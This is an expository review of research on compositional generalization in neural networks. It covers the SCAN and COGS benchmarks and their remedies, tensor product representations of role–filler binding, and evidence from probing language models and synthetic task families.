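Word order can change the meaning of a command. "Walk after jump" and "jump after walk" contain the same words but describe opposite sequences of actions. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a benchmark of such commands, to test whether networks can follow a command containing a familiar word when that word never appeared in such commands during training.

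### Commands and action sequences

The task is to translate a command into a sequence of actions:

- "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP.
- "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP.
- "run left after jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP LTURN RUN.

The word "opposite" adds two turns before an action, and "around" repeats a turn and the action four times. A grammar with 13 words and six actions generates all 20,910 commands, and each command has exactly one correct answer.

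Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. One network compressed the command into a vector, and a second network turned that vector into actions. The researchers tried 180 designs on several splits of the commands. The table gives the best result for each split.

| Split | Missing from training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
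| Length | Every command that needs more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | Every longer command that contains "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "Jump" | Every longer command that contains "jump" | 1.2% |

The random split is easier than it looks because the network mostly has to join two familiar halves. Even a training sample of 2% of the commands contained every part that the test commands joined with "and" or "after", on average eight times each. One network scored about 54% after training on 2% of the commands and about 93% after training on 4%.

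On the length split, the networks succeeded mainly on the shortest test sequences, and accuracy fell sharply between 25 and 26 actions. The networks failed partly because they stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni forced the best network to produce the right number of actions, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. The training set also has no commands of the form "jump around left thrice" with "jump", "walk", "run" or "look", because they need 24 actions and are too long to be included. According to *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020), about 80% of the test commands contain this pattern.

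### Why "jump twice" fails

Suppose a learner finds the training command most similar in wording and copies its answer. "Jump twice" differs by one word from "jump", "walk twice", "run twice" and "look twice", so the learner would output JUMP, WALK WALK, RUN RUN or LOOK LOOK, all of which are wrong. It would score 0% on the "jump" test, because the only training answer that contains JUMP is JUMP alone, and every test command requires at least one more action.

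The recurrent networks' internal vectors had a similar limitation, although the networks did not copy answers in this literal way. Lake and Baroni compared the vectors for different commands by cosine similarity, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. The closest training command to "run twice" was "look twice", at 0.72. The closest to "jump twice" was "walk and walk", at only 0.19. "Jump" on its own had a similarity of at most 0.15 to any other command, while "run" and "look" had a similarity of 0.73. In Hinton's family tree network, training on Charlotte could help with Colin because their codes overlapped, but the code for "jump" had little in common with the code for "walk", so training on "walk twice" did little to help with "jump twice".

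The training data also favour a wrong rule. They never include JUMP in a longer sequence, just as the family tree data never paired Colin with James, so a network can fit them perfectly by never producing JUMP in a longer sequence. In a typical run, one network got only two test commands right, "jump and run opposite right" and "jump and walk around left thrice". In both, JUMP comes first, as it did in training.

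"Turn left" is easier because its action, LTURN, appears in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left". Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) isolated this effect in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* by changing the meaning of "jump" to WALK throughout the benchmark. "Jump" still occurred only on its own in training, but a transformer scored almost 100% on the longer commands.

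Lake and Baroni found the same weakness in a small translation experiment. They added 1,000 copies of "I am daxy", with an invented French equivalent, to a training set of English and French sentences. The network correctly translated only one of eight new sentences with "daxy". It got all eight right for "tired", which appeared in 80 different constructions in training.

### Adding more verbs

One remedy is to show the network some longer commands with "jump". After training on eight of them, Lake and Baroni's best network for this test scored 38.3% on the rest, and after 32 it scored 88.4%. But this weakens the test, which measures whether a network can use a word in longer commands after a single example.

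In the original training set, only three verbs ("walk", "run" and "look") appear in longer commands. Patel and colleagues still showed "jump" only on its own, but added invented verbs that follow the same rules as the original three, such as "swim" and "clap". They removed other examples so that the training set did not grow. With enough verbs, transformers became nearly perfect on the original test. They could do well with only 2,000 training examples, less than a fifth of the original number.

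As the number of verbs grew, the learned vector for "jump" moved closer to the vectors for the other verbs. Lake and Baroni's networks lacked this similarity. A likely reason is that a network can learn the uses of three verbs separately, but with many verbs a shared rule is easier to learn.

In another experiment, Patel and colleagues first trained a transformer on 50 verbs, then continued training on the original SCAN data. The network failed on "jump" when this second stage could change all the weights, but was nearly perfect when it could change only the word vectors and the output layer. In the second case, the frozen weights already contained the rules for "twice" and "around", so training only had to place the vector for "jump" among those of the other verbs.

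Each extra verb has to appear in several longer commands. The networks did poorly when most of the extra verbs appeared in only one. Larger networks also tended to do worse on "jump", although networks of every size were nearly perfect on a random split. This suggests that the larger ones memorized more.

*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) repeated this approach with 120 versions of the training set. With no added verbs, transformers scored about 0–3% on "jump". With 90 added verbs, average accuracy reached 93%, but it fell to 76% when the training set also included 90 new ways of combining a verb with a direction. The total amount of data stayed about the same, so adding these combinations left fewer examples of each verb.

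The approach also worked for words that rearrange other words. Moisio and colleagues included only one training example of "opposite", "walk opposite right", and added invented words that combine a verb and a direction in other orders. As they added more of these words, accuracy on new uses of "opposite" rose about as much as it had for "jump". As with the coloured shapes, more varied training examples helped where more examples of the same kind would not have.

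### Practice with changing word meanings

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, kept a standard transformer but changed how they trained it. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains the network on a long series of small tasks. In each task, the network receives a few instructions with their answers and a new instruction to carry out. The examples might show what "skip" and "jump twice" mean, and the new instruction might be "skip twice".

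Because word meanings change from one task to the next, the network does better if its weights encode a general procedure for finding the meanings in the examples and combining them, rather than the meanings themselves.

Lake and Baroni compared this network with 25 people on an invented language. The word "dax" stood for a red circle and "lug" for a blue one. "Fep" repeated the previous word's circle three times, and "kiki" swapped what came before it with what came after, so "dax kiki lug" meant a blue circle followed by a red one. After 14 examples, people responded to ten new instructions.

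People gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time. The best of ten trained networks averaged 82.4% when Lake and Baroni sampled its answers according to the probabilities it assigned, and 100% when they always took its most probable answer. On sequences longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. The rules of the test language did not appear in training.

The network's average accuracy closely matches people's partly because its training included typical human mistakes as target answers, at about the rate people made them. The distribution of errors still differed. Translating every word as a single circle accounted for 24.4% of people's errors but 56.3% of the network's.

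Lake and Baroni reshuffled the meanings of SCAN's words between tasks, which reduced a transformer's error rate on the "jump" split from 99.27% to 0.22%. Reshuffling may also have placed the action JUMP in longer answers during training, and Patel and colleagues' experiment with WALK shows how much that alone can help.

On the length split, the same method got every answer wrong. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new task resembles the practice tasks, even if the instruction itself is new. The network's success with longer sequences in the invented language suggests that different practice tasks might help with length too.

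### Splitting a command into parts

Large language models made it possible to attempt SCAN without further training. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) prompted a version of GPT-3 with eight examples of how to split a long command into shorter ones and 14 of how to translate commands into actions.

*Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) illustrates the method with "look around right thrice and walk twice". The model first splits this command into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". It then translates the parts in order, and each answer becomes part of the input for the next step. To translate "look around right thrice", the model only has to repeat its answer for "look around right" three times.

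Zhou and colleagues' method scored 99.7% on the length split and did equally well on the other splits. With the same 14 translation examples but without breaking commands into parts, the model scored 16.2%, even though the examples spelled out the reasoning. It scored 16.7% when the examples contained only commands and answers.

In six of the 13 remaining errors, the model misapplied "twice" or "thrice" after "around", for example by producing nine repetitions instead of 12 (three times four). In the other seven, it treated "after" as "and", so it put the actions in the wrong order.

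However, people supplied much of the solution. Zhou and colleagues chose examples that covered the meaning of every construction in SCAN, and the splitting examples showed where to divide a command. A separate program expanded shorthand such as "LOOK" * 2 into the final sequence. The experiment therefore shows that the model could apply known rules in long combinations, but not that it could discover them from ordinary training data.

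In later systems, the model learns how to split the task. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, study software that keeps a long input outside the model and lets the model write code to pass pieces of it to further model calls. They trained such systems on short tasks and tested them on tasks 2 to 64 times longer. The best system improved almost as much on the long tasks as on the short ones, while the model without the software improved less. They attribute this to each call receiving a familiar kind of input even when the whole task is new.

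### Measuring how new the combinations are

Each of the original SCAN splits withholds one feature that Lake and Baroni chose by hand. Keysers and colleagues wanted a general measure of how much the combinations in a test differ from those in training. Their benchmark, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), records the grammar rules used to generate each question. They call the individual rules atoms and combinations of rules compounds.

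They calculate the divergence between a training set and a test set as

D = 1 − Σ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α)

where pₖ is the share of atom or compound k in training and qₖ is its share in the test. D is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have nothing in common.

For atoms, α is 0.5, which weights the training and test sets equally. For compounds, α is 0.1, so the sum depends mainly on whether a compound occurs in training at all. A compound that makes up half of the test set adds 0.50 to the sum if it also makes up half of the training set, 0.34 if it makes up only 1% of the training set, and nothing if it is absent. With α at 0.5, a 1% share would add only 0.07.

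Keysers and colleagues made their hardest splits by maximizing compound divergence while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. On SCAN, compound divergence was about 0.74 for these splits, 0.44 for a length split and 0.05 for a random one. Three network designs scored between 1.1% and 6.1% on the hardest SCAN splits, but nearly 100% on random ones. On CFQ, compound divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy across splits, while differences in length accounted for 11–22%.

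Training a model to predict more than the answers can make these splits much easier. *Inducing Transformer's Compositional Generalization Ability via Auxiliary Sequence Prediction Tasks* (2021) describes a transformer that also learned to predict two sequences related to each command's structure. It scored 97.8% on one of the hardest SCAN splits after training on only 418 examples.

Compound divergence is less reliable as a general guide to difficulty. In Moisio and colleagues' experiments, adding verbs raised both compound divergence and accuracy, because the training set gained combinations that the test lacked. High divergence can therefore mean that the test is harder or that the training set is more varied. The two studies are not fully comparable, though, since atom divergence also rose in Moisio and colleagues' data, while Keysers and colleagues kept it low.

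### Model size and recent language models

Larger models do not always do better on such tests. *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Qiu, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) tested models with up to 540 billion parameters on translating sentences into formal representations. With all weights fine-tuned, larger models generally did no better than smaller ones, or did worse. When the models instead learned from examples in their input, larger ones did better, but much smaller fine-tuned models usually still beat them. Larger models were better at the syntax of the output but more prone to some kinds of overfitting.

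In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) report newer results for two fairly small language models. They first fine-tuned each model on correct answers, then added reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several complete answers and training favours the better ones. The ranges in the table cover two ways of scoring those answers.

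| Model and training | SCAN, length | SCAN, "turn left" | CFQ, hardest splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, correct answers only | 11.9% | 69.0% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with reinforcement learning | 18.5–23.4% | 70.7–71.5% | 83.1–83.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, correct answers only | 18.4% | 78.1% | 78.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, with reinforcement learning | 21.8–22.7% | 78.8–79.1% | 80.5–80.8% |

These models did far better on CFQ than the networks of 2019, which scored below 20%. But they were barely better than the best recurrent network of 2017 on SCAN's length split, and worse than it on "turn left".

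Both benchmarks have been public on GitHub for years, so the models' pre-training data may include them. If so, the models still failed to solve the length split, but the exposure could have contributed to their gains on CFQ.

The strongest models of 2025 and 2026 seem to have no published SCAN scores. Recent work more often uses the benchmark to study small transformers trained from scratch, as Moisio and colleagues do. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026), for example, varies the share of commands used for training from 4% to 80%.

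A high score on the "jump" split from a leading model would also be hard to interpret. "Jump" is common in pre-training text, so a model could have seen "jump twice" without ever having seen SCAN. *Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025) argues more generally that larger training sets reduce how much a model has to generalize, because fewer inputs are new to it. A fair test would need invented words, like those in Lake and Baroni's comparison with people.

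### What SCAN settles in the 1988 debate

The "jump" split tests systematicity almost directly, and systematicity is the property on which Fodor and Pylyshyn based their objection. Anyone who understands "jump" and "walk twice" should also understand "jump twice". With the remedies, an ordinary transformer can learn to do this without built-in symbolic rules.

Lake and Baroni's transformer mastered "jump" only after practice with changing word meanings, so the ability came from the training. These results therefore do not show that networks of this kind must be systematic. Lake and Baroni suggest that people may also acquire the ability partly through practice, and point out that people often depart from strict rules.

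But they acknowledge that children do not learn language from a long series of artificial grammars. So they have not shown that normal development reliably produces a systematic network, which was the second part of the explanation Chalmers asked for. Least-to-most prompting is even weaker evidence against Fodor and Pylyshyn, who could reply that the examples supply a symbol system and the network merely implements it.

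Success on SCAN also may not carry over to other tasks. When *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) reversed the benchmark, so that networks had to recover commands from actions, models that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well. Conversely, *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?* (2021) points out that the kinds of networks that fail SCAN have been very successful in practical language tasks, and asks whether those tasks need the ability SCAN tests.

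Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge also included productivity, the ability to build ever longer expressions from the same parts. Meta-learning has not met that part of the challenge on SCAN, because it failed on the length split.

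## COGS: understanding known words in new grammatical roles

SCAN has only 13 words, and its commands have no subjects, so it can't test Fodor and Pylyshyn's example, in which John and the girl swap roles. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) is a benchmark of English sentences built to test such role changes. Some of its nouns appear only as subjects in training, and the test uses them as objects.

### From sentence to logical form

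The task is to translate a sentence into a logical form, a notation for who did what to whom. The noun "hedgehog" appears in a single training sentence, as the subject. In Kim and Linzen's example, that sentence is "A hedgehog ate the cake", which becomes

\*cake(x₄); hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄)

The numbers are word positions, counted from zero, and an asterisk stands for "the". The agent performs the action and the theme undergoes it. A test sentence such as "The baby liked the hedgehog" should become

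\*baby(x₁); \*hedgehog(x₄); like.agent(x₂, x₁) AND like.theme(x₂, x₄)

A learner that copies the answer for the most similar training sentence always fails here, because no training answer has a hedgehog as its theme.

Kim and Linzen trained transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on 24,155 examples. An answer counted as correct only if the whole logical form matched. On new sentences of familiar kinds, the networks scored 96–99%. On 21 kinds of new combination, the transformers averaged 35%, and the two types of LSTM averaged 32% and 16%. The table shows some of the transformer results, including those from a second experiment with 100 training examples of each key word instead of one.

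| New combination | Test sentence | One example | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject noun as object | The baby liked the hedgehog | 31% | 86% |
| Object noun as subject | The cockroach ate the bat | 87% | 86% |
| Noun seen only on its own, as object | A chief heard the shark | 6% | 82% |
| Active verb in the passive | A muffin was blessed | 99% | 99% |
| Noun with a prepositional phrase, as subject | The cake on the table burned | 0% | 0% |
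| Clauses nested more deeply | Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced | 0% | 0% |

Like "jump" in SCAN, "shark" appears in training only in isolation. With 100 examples of "hedgehog" as a subject, the LSTMs also improved, one from 5% to 93% and the other from 18% to 91%, even though none of those examples used it as an object. But they needed far more exposure than people seem to. Kim and Linzen cite evidence that children can use a noun in a new role before the age of two.

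### New words in old structures, and new structures

The first four rows of the table test lexical generalization, in which a known word appears in a sentence structure that the model has seen with other words. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes this as learning to fill fixed templates. The last two rows test structural generalization, in which the structure itself is new. For example, phrases like "the cake on the table" appear in training as objects but never as subjects.

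Larger networks did not solve the structural cases. A transformer with about five times as many parameters averaged 20% over the whole test, and its results varied widely between runs. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) cites a later experiment in which networks with up to 32 layers still scored near 0% on structural cases. It argues that transformers can do the task in principle but have trouble learning it. *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (2022) reports the same pattern when networks only had to label each word's part of speech, so the difficulty is not specific to meaning.

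The test of modified subjects is arguably unfair. The training data are equally consistent with a rule that prepositional phrases can attach to any noun and a rule that they attach only to objects. People may never face this ambiguity, because children hear these phrases in both roles. In a collection of speech to children, Kim and Linzen found over 100 prepositional phrases on objects and 13 on subjects. Nobody had tested whether people who had never heard such a phrase on a subject would accept one there.

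### How the notation affects the score

Some of the failures come from COGS's output format. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) started with a better-trained transformer, which scored 81.3% overall but still 0% on modified subjects. Each variable in COGS's output consists of three symbols, "x", "_" and a number. Deleting the first two, which carry no meaning, raised accuracy from 74.4% to 91.9% on names that moved from subject to object.

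The variable numbers make modified subjects harder. In training, a modifier such as "on the table" always comes after the verb, so its variables have high numbers and its term never comes first among the unmarked terms of the logical form. The transformer never put it first in the test either. Wu and colleagues moved the object to the front of some sentences, as in "The box in the tent Emma was sold", and added "um" to others. Neither change affects the meaning, but accuracy on modified subjects rose to 20.5%.

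They also joined existing training examples into longer ones, without nesting any clauses more deeply. This greatly improved accuracy on more deeply nested sentences, which suggests that the networks had failed on them mainly because of length. SCAN's length split showed the same weakness.

Their revised benchmark, ReCOGS, includes these changes but numbers the variables at random, so networks can't copy the numbers from word positions. An answer is correct if it matches the reference after renaming variables and reordering terms. Modified subjects remained hard, with average scores of 13.4% for LSTMs and 4.5% for transformers.

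Removing the variables altogether would make the task easier but change what it tests. Wu and colleagues point out that one such format gives "A zebra needs to walk" the meaning "a zebra needs a zebra to walk", where the two zebras could be different animals.

### More kinds of noun phrase

Moisio and colleagues doubt that notation explains most of the failure on modified subjects. Wu and colleagues also added phrases such as "painting the spaceship" to both subjects and objects, which raised accuracy to 24.7%. Moisio and colleagues got 32.0% when they repeated this, but 0.2% when they added the phrases to subjects only. The phrases on subjects should have corrected the numbering problem in both versions, so something else must account for the difference.

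Their explanation is that a network needs evidence that different kinds of noun phrase are interchangeable. COGS has about 400 common nouns, but only three kinds of noun phrase: a name, a simple noun, and a noun with a prepositional phrase. Moisio and colleagues added more kinds one at a time. Each row of the table includes all the additions from the rows above it.

| Training data | Accuracy on modified subjects |
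|---|---|
| Original kinds of sentence, with 60% more examples | 1.7% |
| Phrases such as "eating a bone" on subjects | 6.2% |
| The same phrases on objects | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses, such as "that walked" | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two artificial kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

The verb tenses served as a check because they add variety but no new noun phrases, and they made little difference. Extra sentences of the original kinds did not help either (first row). As with the added verbs in SCAN, the useful variety was of the same type as the withheld item.

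The last step is weaker evidence than the others because the artificial phrases, such as "the dog a2 a deck", have the same word order as a prepositional phrase, although their logical form uses a different label. Accuracy also varied a lot between runs in several of the middle rows. But the results show that an ordinary transformer can learn to handle a structure that was absent from its training data.

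### Systems with grammar rules

SLOG, a 2023 extension of COGS, tests 17 kinds of new structure. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) reports the highest score so far, 90.7%, using a system that combines a neural network with hand-written grammar rules. The previous best was 70.8%.

In Wei's system, the network gives each content word a grammatical type, and fixed rules combine the types. "Burned", for example, needs a noun phrase on its left to form a sentence. "On the table" attaches to a noun phrase on its left and produces a larger noun phrase. This larger phrase can be a subject or an object, so the rules cover modified subjects even if the training data contain none.

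*Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) describes an earlier system that had to learn the rules for combining types from data. It scored 100% on 11 of the 17 categories and 0% on four. On another category it scored 41.4%, getting all 414 sentences of some structures right and all 586 sentences of the others wrong. These 586 sentences were questions about the object of an active verb, such as "What did a mouse award to a girl?". Without its object, the verb needs a type that it never has in training.

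| System | All 17 categories | Subjects with a prepositional phrase | Subjects with a relative clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained from scratch | 27.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| T5 | 40.6% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| LLaMA | 40.1% | 28.9% | 29.5% |
| AM-Parser (previous best, hand-written rules) | 70.8% | 57.6% | 55.8% |
| Wei, learned rules | 67.3% | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| Wei, hand-written rules | 90.7% | 94.5% | 52.0% |

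The hand-written rules supply much of the generalization that the benchmark was meant to test, as the prompts did in least-to-most prompting. The scores for T5 and LLaMA are also a poor guide to current language models, because the two models date from 2020 and 2023.

As with SCAN, a fair test of newer, pre-trained models would need words that were not in their pre-training data. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) reports that pre-trained models did much worse when such words replaced the withheld ones. Models without pre-training were unaffected.

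### The binding problem

To handle "hedgehog" correctly in both roles, a network must encode which noun fills which role. Keeping these pairings separate is called the binding problem.

Suppose that a network represents a sentence by adding one vector for each word, as in a linear factorization where the only concepts are which words are present. Let the vector for "cats" be (2, 1) and the vector for "dogs" be (1, 3). "Chase" adds the same vector to both sentences, so it can't help to tell them apart. Leaving it out, "cats chase dogs" gives

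(2, 1) + (1, 3) = (3, 4)

and "dogs chase cats" gives (1, 3) + (2, 1), which is also (3, 4). Addition ignores order, so no later layer can work out who is chasing whom.

A model could distinguish the two sentences by giving each pairing of word and role its own vector, such as one for cats-as-subject and another for cats-as-object. But if "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training, the vector for hedgehog-as-object stays untrained. Fodor and Pylyshyn criticized this kind of role-specific code.

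Smolensky's tensor product representation (1990) instead calculates the code for a pairing from two reusable vectors, one for the filler and one for the role. In this example, the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (1, −1). Binding multiplies each number in the filler by each number in the role to give a grid of numbers. The code for the sentence is the sum of these grids. In the table, a semicolon separates the rows of each grid.

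| | Cats chase dogs | Dogs chase cats |
|---|---|---|
| Subject bound to its role | [2, 2; 1, 1] | [1, 1; 3, 3] |
| Object bound to its role | [1, −1; 3, −3] | [2, −2; 1, −1] |
| Sum | [3, 1; 4, −2] | [3, −1; 4, 2] |

The two sums now differ. To recover the subject of the first sentence, multiply each row of its sum by the subject role, add the results within each row, and divide by 2, the squared length of the role vector:

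(3·1 + 1·1, 4·1 − 2·1)/2 = (4, 2)/2 = (2, 1)

This is the vector for "cats". The same calculation with the object role gives (3 − 1, 4 + 2)/2 = (1, 3), the vector for "dogs". It works because the two role vectors are at right angles, so the other pairing contributes zero. Exact recovery is also possible when the role vectors are not at right angles, as long as they are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), but the recovery vectors then differ from the role vectors.

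The method also provides a code for pairings that never occurred in training. If the vector for "hedgehog" is (3, 2), then the code for a hedgehog as object is [3, −3; 2, −2]. A network could learn the filler from sentences with a hedgehog as subject, and the role from sentences with other objects. Lippl and Stachenfeld's kernel machines, however, had no term for an unseen pair.

Binding also becomes harder as the number of items grows if a network compares items by similarity. *Bound by Semanticity* (Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that treats two items as similar when they lie within a fixed distance of each other. Let b be the share of all items within that distance of any given item. In the simplest case, the model picks which of two items is identical to a third with probability 1 − b/2, and which is closer to a new item with probability ½ + b − b².

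If b is close to 0, the model behaves like a very narrow Gaussian kernel, which distinguishes items almost perfectly but generalizes no better than chance. At b = ½, both probabilities are 75%. The chance of identifying an item then falls to about 47% with four items and 25% with eight. Nurisso and colleagues found similar limits in large models that process images and text.

### Finding role–filler pairs in language models

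A designer can build a network around tensor products, but ordinary networks might also develop similar codes through training. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, test this with a method called DISCOVER:

1. The researchers choose a trained network and propose a set of fillers and roles, such as the letters in a list and their positions.
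2. They train a separate tensor product model to reproduce the network's internal vectors as closely as possible. It learns a vector for each filler and role, and a final linear step that reshapes their combined grid into one vector.
3. They put the reproduced vectors into the original network in place of its own and check whether it still gives the right answers.

One set of small recurrent networks learned to reverse lists of letters. When vectors from a tensor product model replaced the networks' own encodings, the networks remained at least 99.98% accurate in all ten runs if the model's roles were positions counted from both ends of the list. Accuracy was poor if every letter had the same role. A tensor product model can't reproduce every code, so its success depends on choosing suitable roles.

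McCoy and colleagues then studied seven language models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. They took each model's vector for the full stop at the end of a sentence, which they expected to carry information about the whole sentence, and trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from it. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the network's reconstructions were perfect both from the original vector and from DISCOVER's approximation of it.

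For more complex sentences, the approximations worked better than the originals. With vectors from the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the reconstruction network scored 71% on the originals and 96% on the approximations. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the language model contains a noisy version of the role–filler structure, which DISCOVER reproduces without the noise.

A separate network did the reconstructing, so these results don't show that the language models themselves use the structure. McCoy and colleagues therefore tested GPT-OSS on arithmetic, logic, computer code and three kinds of sentence transformation. In every layer, they replaced its vectors for the variable part of the input. With roles designed for each task, GPT-OSS's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its normal level.

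They also edited individual pairings. To move "polite" from the object to the subject in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the code for "polite" as an adjective on the object and added the code for "polite" as an adjective on the subject. GPT-OSS should then respond as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". In an arithmetic example, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34. Across 31 kinds of edit, GPT-OSS gave the intended response 90.3% of the time on average.

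McCoy and colleagues see this as support for a middle position in the debate that Fodor and Pylyshyn began. The networks depend on something like symbols, but the edits sometimes fail, which would not happen if the networks implemented a symbol system exactly.

### Pairings withheld from the analysis

DISCOVER might succeed by learning a separate code for every pairing, without finding a general way that the network combines fillers with roles. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairings from DISCOVER's training, then tested it on inputs that contained them. In the case of the letter lists, for example, it never trained on a list with C in third place.

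The networks were trained as usual, with nothing withheld. The experiment therefore tests only whether a network's codes for different pairings follow a common pattern, whereas COGS tests whether a network can handle pairings that were absent from its training.

The baseline is the best possible score if the codes follow no such pattern. Suppose a list of six letters contains three pairings that are new to DISCOVER. The three familiar letters can go in their correct places, which leaves three letters for three empty places. There are 3! = 6 ways to arrange them, so a guess is right one time in six. With n new pairings, the baseline is 1/n!, which is 50% for two and about 4% for four.

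For all seven language models, DISCOVER did substantially better than this baseline on the full-stop vectors. When several pairings were new, it also beat the baseline on every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic, five of the six. GPT-OSS may store combinations of numbers and positions separately, but noise in the approximation could also explain the failure. The arithmetic edits mostly succeeded, but they used pairings that DISCOVER had trained on, so they don't show which explanation is right.

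### Compositional codes without compositional behaviour

These findings are hard to reconcile with the COGS results. If networks combine fillers and roles systematically, a network that knows "hedgehog" as a subject should also understand it as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop compositional codes only for the combinations they see in training.

They illustrate this with word2vec, which learns one vector per word from the contexts in which the word appears. In a well-known example, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". Later researchers have questioned such results, but suppose the pattern holds exactly. Word2vec is a lookup table, and nothing in its design links the four vectors. If the training text never contained "queen", its vector would stay arbitrary, even though the other three vectors would determine what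 it should be.

It is not yet known whether transformers fail for the same reason. Unlike word2vec, a transformer computes a word's vector using the word's context, so it could produce a sensible code for a new pairing. Researchers could test this by withholding pairings from a network's own training and then examining its codes for them.

Even if the network encoded a sentence correctly, it could still give the wrong answer. The similarity of two tensor product pairings is the similarity of their fillers multiplied by the similarity of their roles. The subject and object roles in the worked example are at right angles, so hedgehog-as-subject and hedgehog-as-object have a similarity of zero. If later layers learn a separate response to each whole pairing, training on one doesn't improve the response to the other. To generalize, the network has to recover the filler first and then process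 it the same way whatever its role. Training on nouns that occur in both roles makes it more likely to learn this, but it can fit the COGS training data equally well by treating "hedgehog" as always a subject.

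## Synthetic task families: when more data and larger networks are enough

Larger networks did not solve the hardest parts of SCAN and COGS, and extra images of the same combinations did not help the image classifiers. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, describe a setting where scale does help. They trained ordinary networks on artificial tasks that share a fixed set of parts. The networks learned to handle new combinations of the parts if the networks were large enough and the training set included enough different tasks.

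### Tasks built from shared modules

In each task, the network has to reproduce the outputs of a small target network. The target networks come from a generator called a hyperteacher, which has M modules, each a matrix of weights. It makes a task by choosing up to K modules and adding them up:

y = Ω ReLU(Σ zₖΘₖx)

Here x is a list of 16 input numbers, Θₖ is the matrix of module k, and zₖ is that module's strength, between 0.5 and 1. The matrix Ω is the same for every task and turns 16 hidden values into 16 outputs. The number of tasks grows roughly as Mᴷ. With M = 16 and K = 3, there are 16 single modules, 120 pairs and 560 triples, not counting different strengths.

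The modules' outputs do not simply add up, because ReLU replaces negative values with zero. If a hidden unit receives 3 from one module and −2 from another, its value is 3 for the first module alone, 0 for the second alone and 1 for both together. The additive rule that worked for the faces would predict 3.

Redhardt and colleagues gave a multilayer network the input x and a description of the task. They withheld some combinations of modules from training and tested the network on those. Since they drew new values of x throughout training, "more data" here mainly means more distinct tasks.

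A nearest-neighbour learner would do better on these tasks than on SCAN. Suppose it has learned every training task perfectly and must predict the output for modules 1, 2 and 3 at full strength. If only this triple is missing from training, the closest task descriptions are those of the pairs 1+2, 1+3 and 2+3. Each module appears in two of the three pairs, so without the ReLU step, the average of the pairs' outputs would be two thirds of the correct output, giving an R² of about 0.89. A score of 0.9 on withheld triples would therefore be weak evidence that a network had combined the modules correctly.

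### More tasks and larger networks

Redhardt and colleagues increased the number of training tasks by adding modules, allowing more modules per task, or withholding a smaller share of the tasks. Each change improved performance on withheld tasks. The number of training tasks needed for an R² above 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of tasks, so larger families required a smaller share of their tasks in training. Transformers needed fewer training tasks than ordinary multilayer networks. Target networks with three hidden layers made the problem harder, but adding tasks still helped.

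With enough training tasks, wider and deeper networks also did better. This held for six ways of describing a task:

- Identity: the list of module strengths.
- Orthogonal: the same list after multiplication by a fixed orthogonal matrix, which mixes the strengths.
- Language: an instruction in words.
- Invertible network: the strengths after a nonlinear transformation that loses no information.
- Interval shuffle: the strengths after cutting their range into intervals and rearranging the intervals.
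- Few-shot: examples of the task's inputs and outputs.

The table gives R² values for M = 16 and K = 3. The middle columns show how well a linear decoder recovered the module strengths from the description and from the network's third hidden layer, in that order.

| Task description | Decoding from description | Decoding from third layer | Performance on withheld tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
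| Orthogonal | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Language | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Invertible network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Interval shuffle | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Few-shot | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

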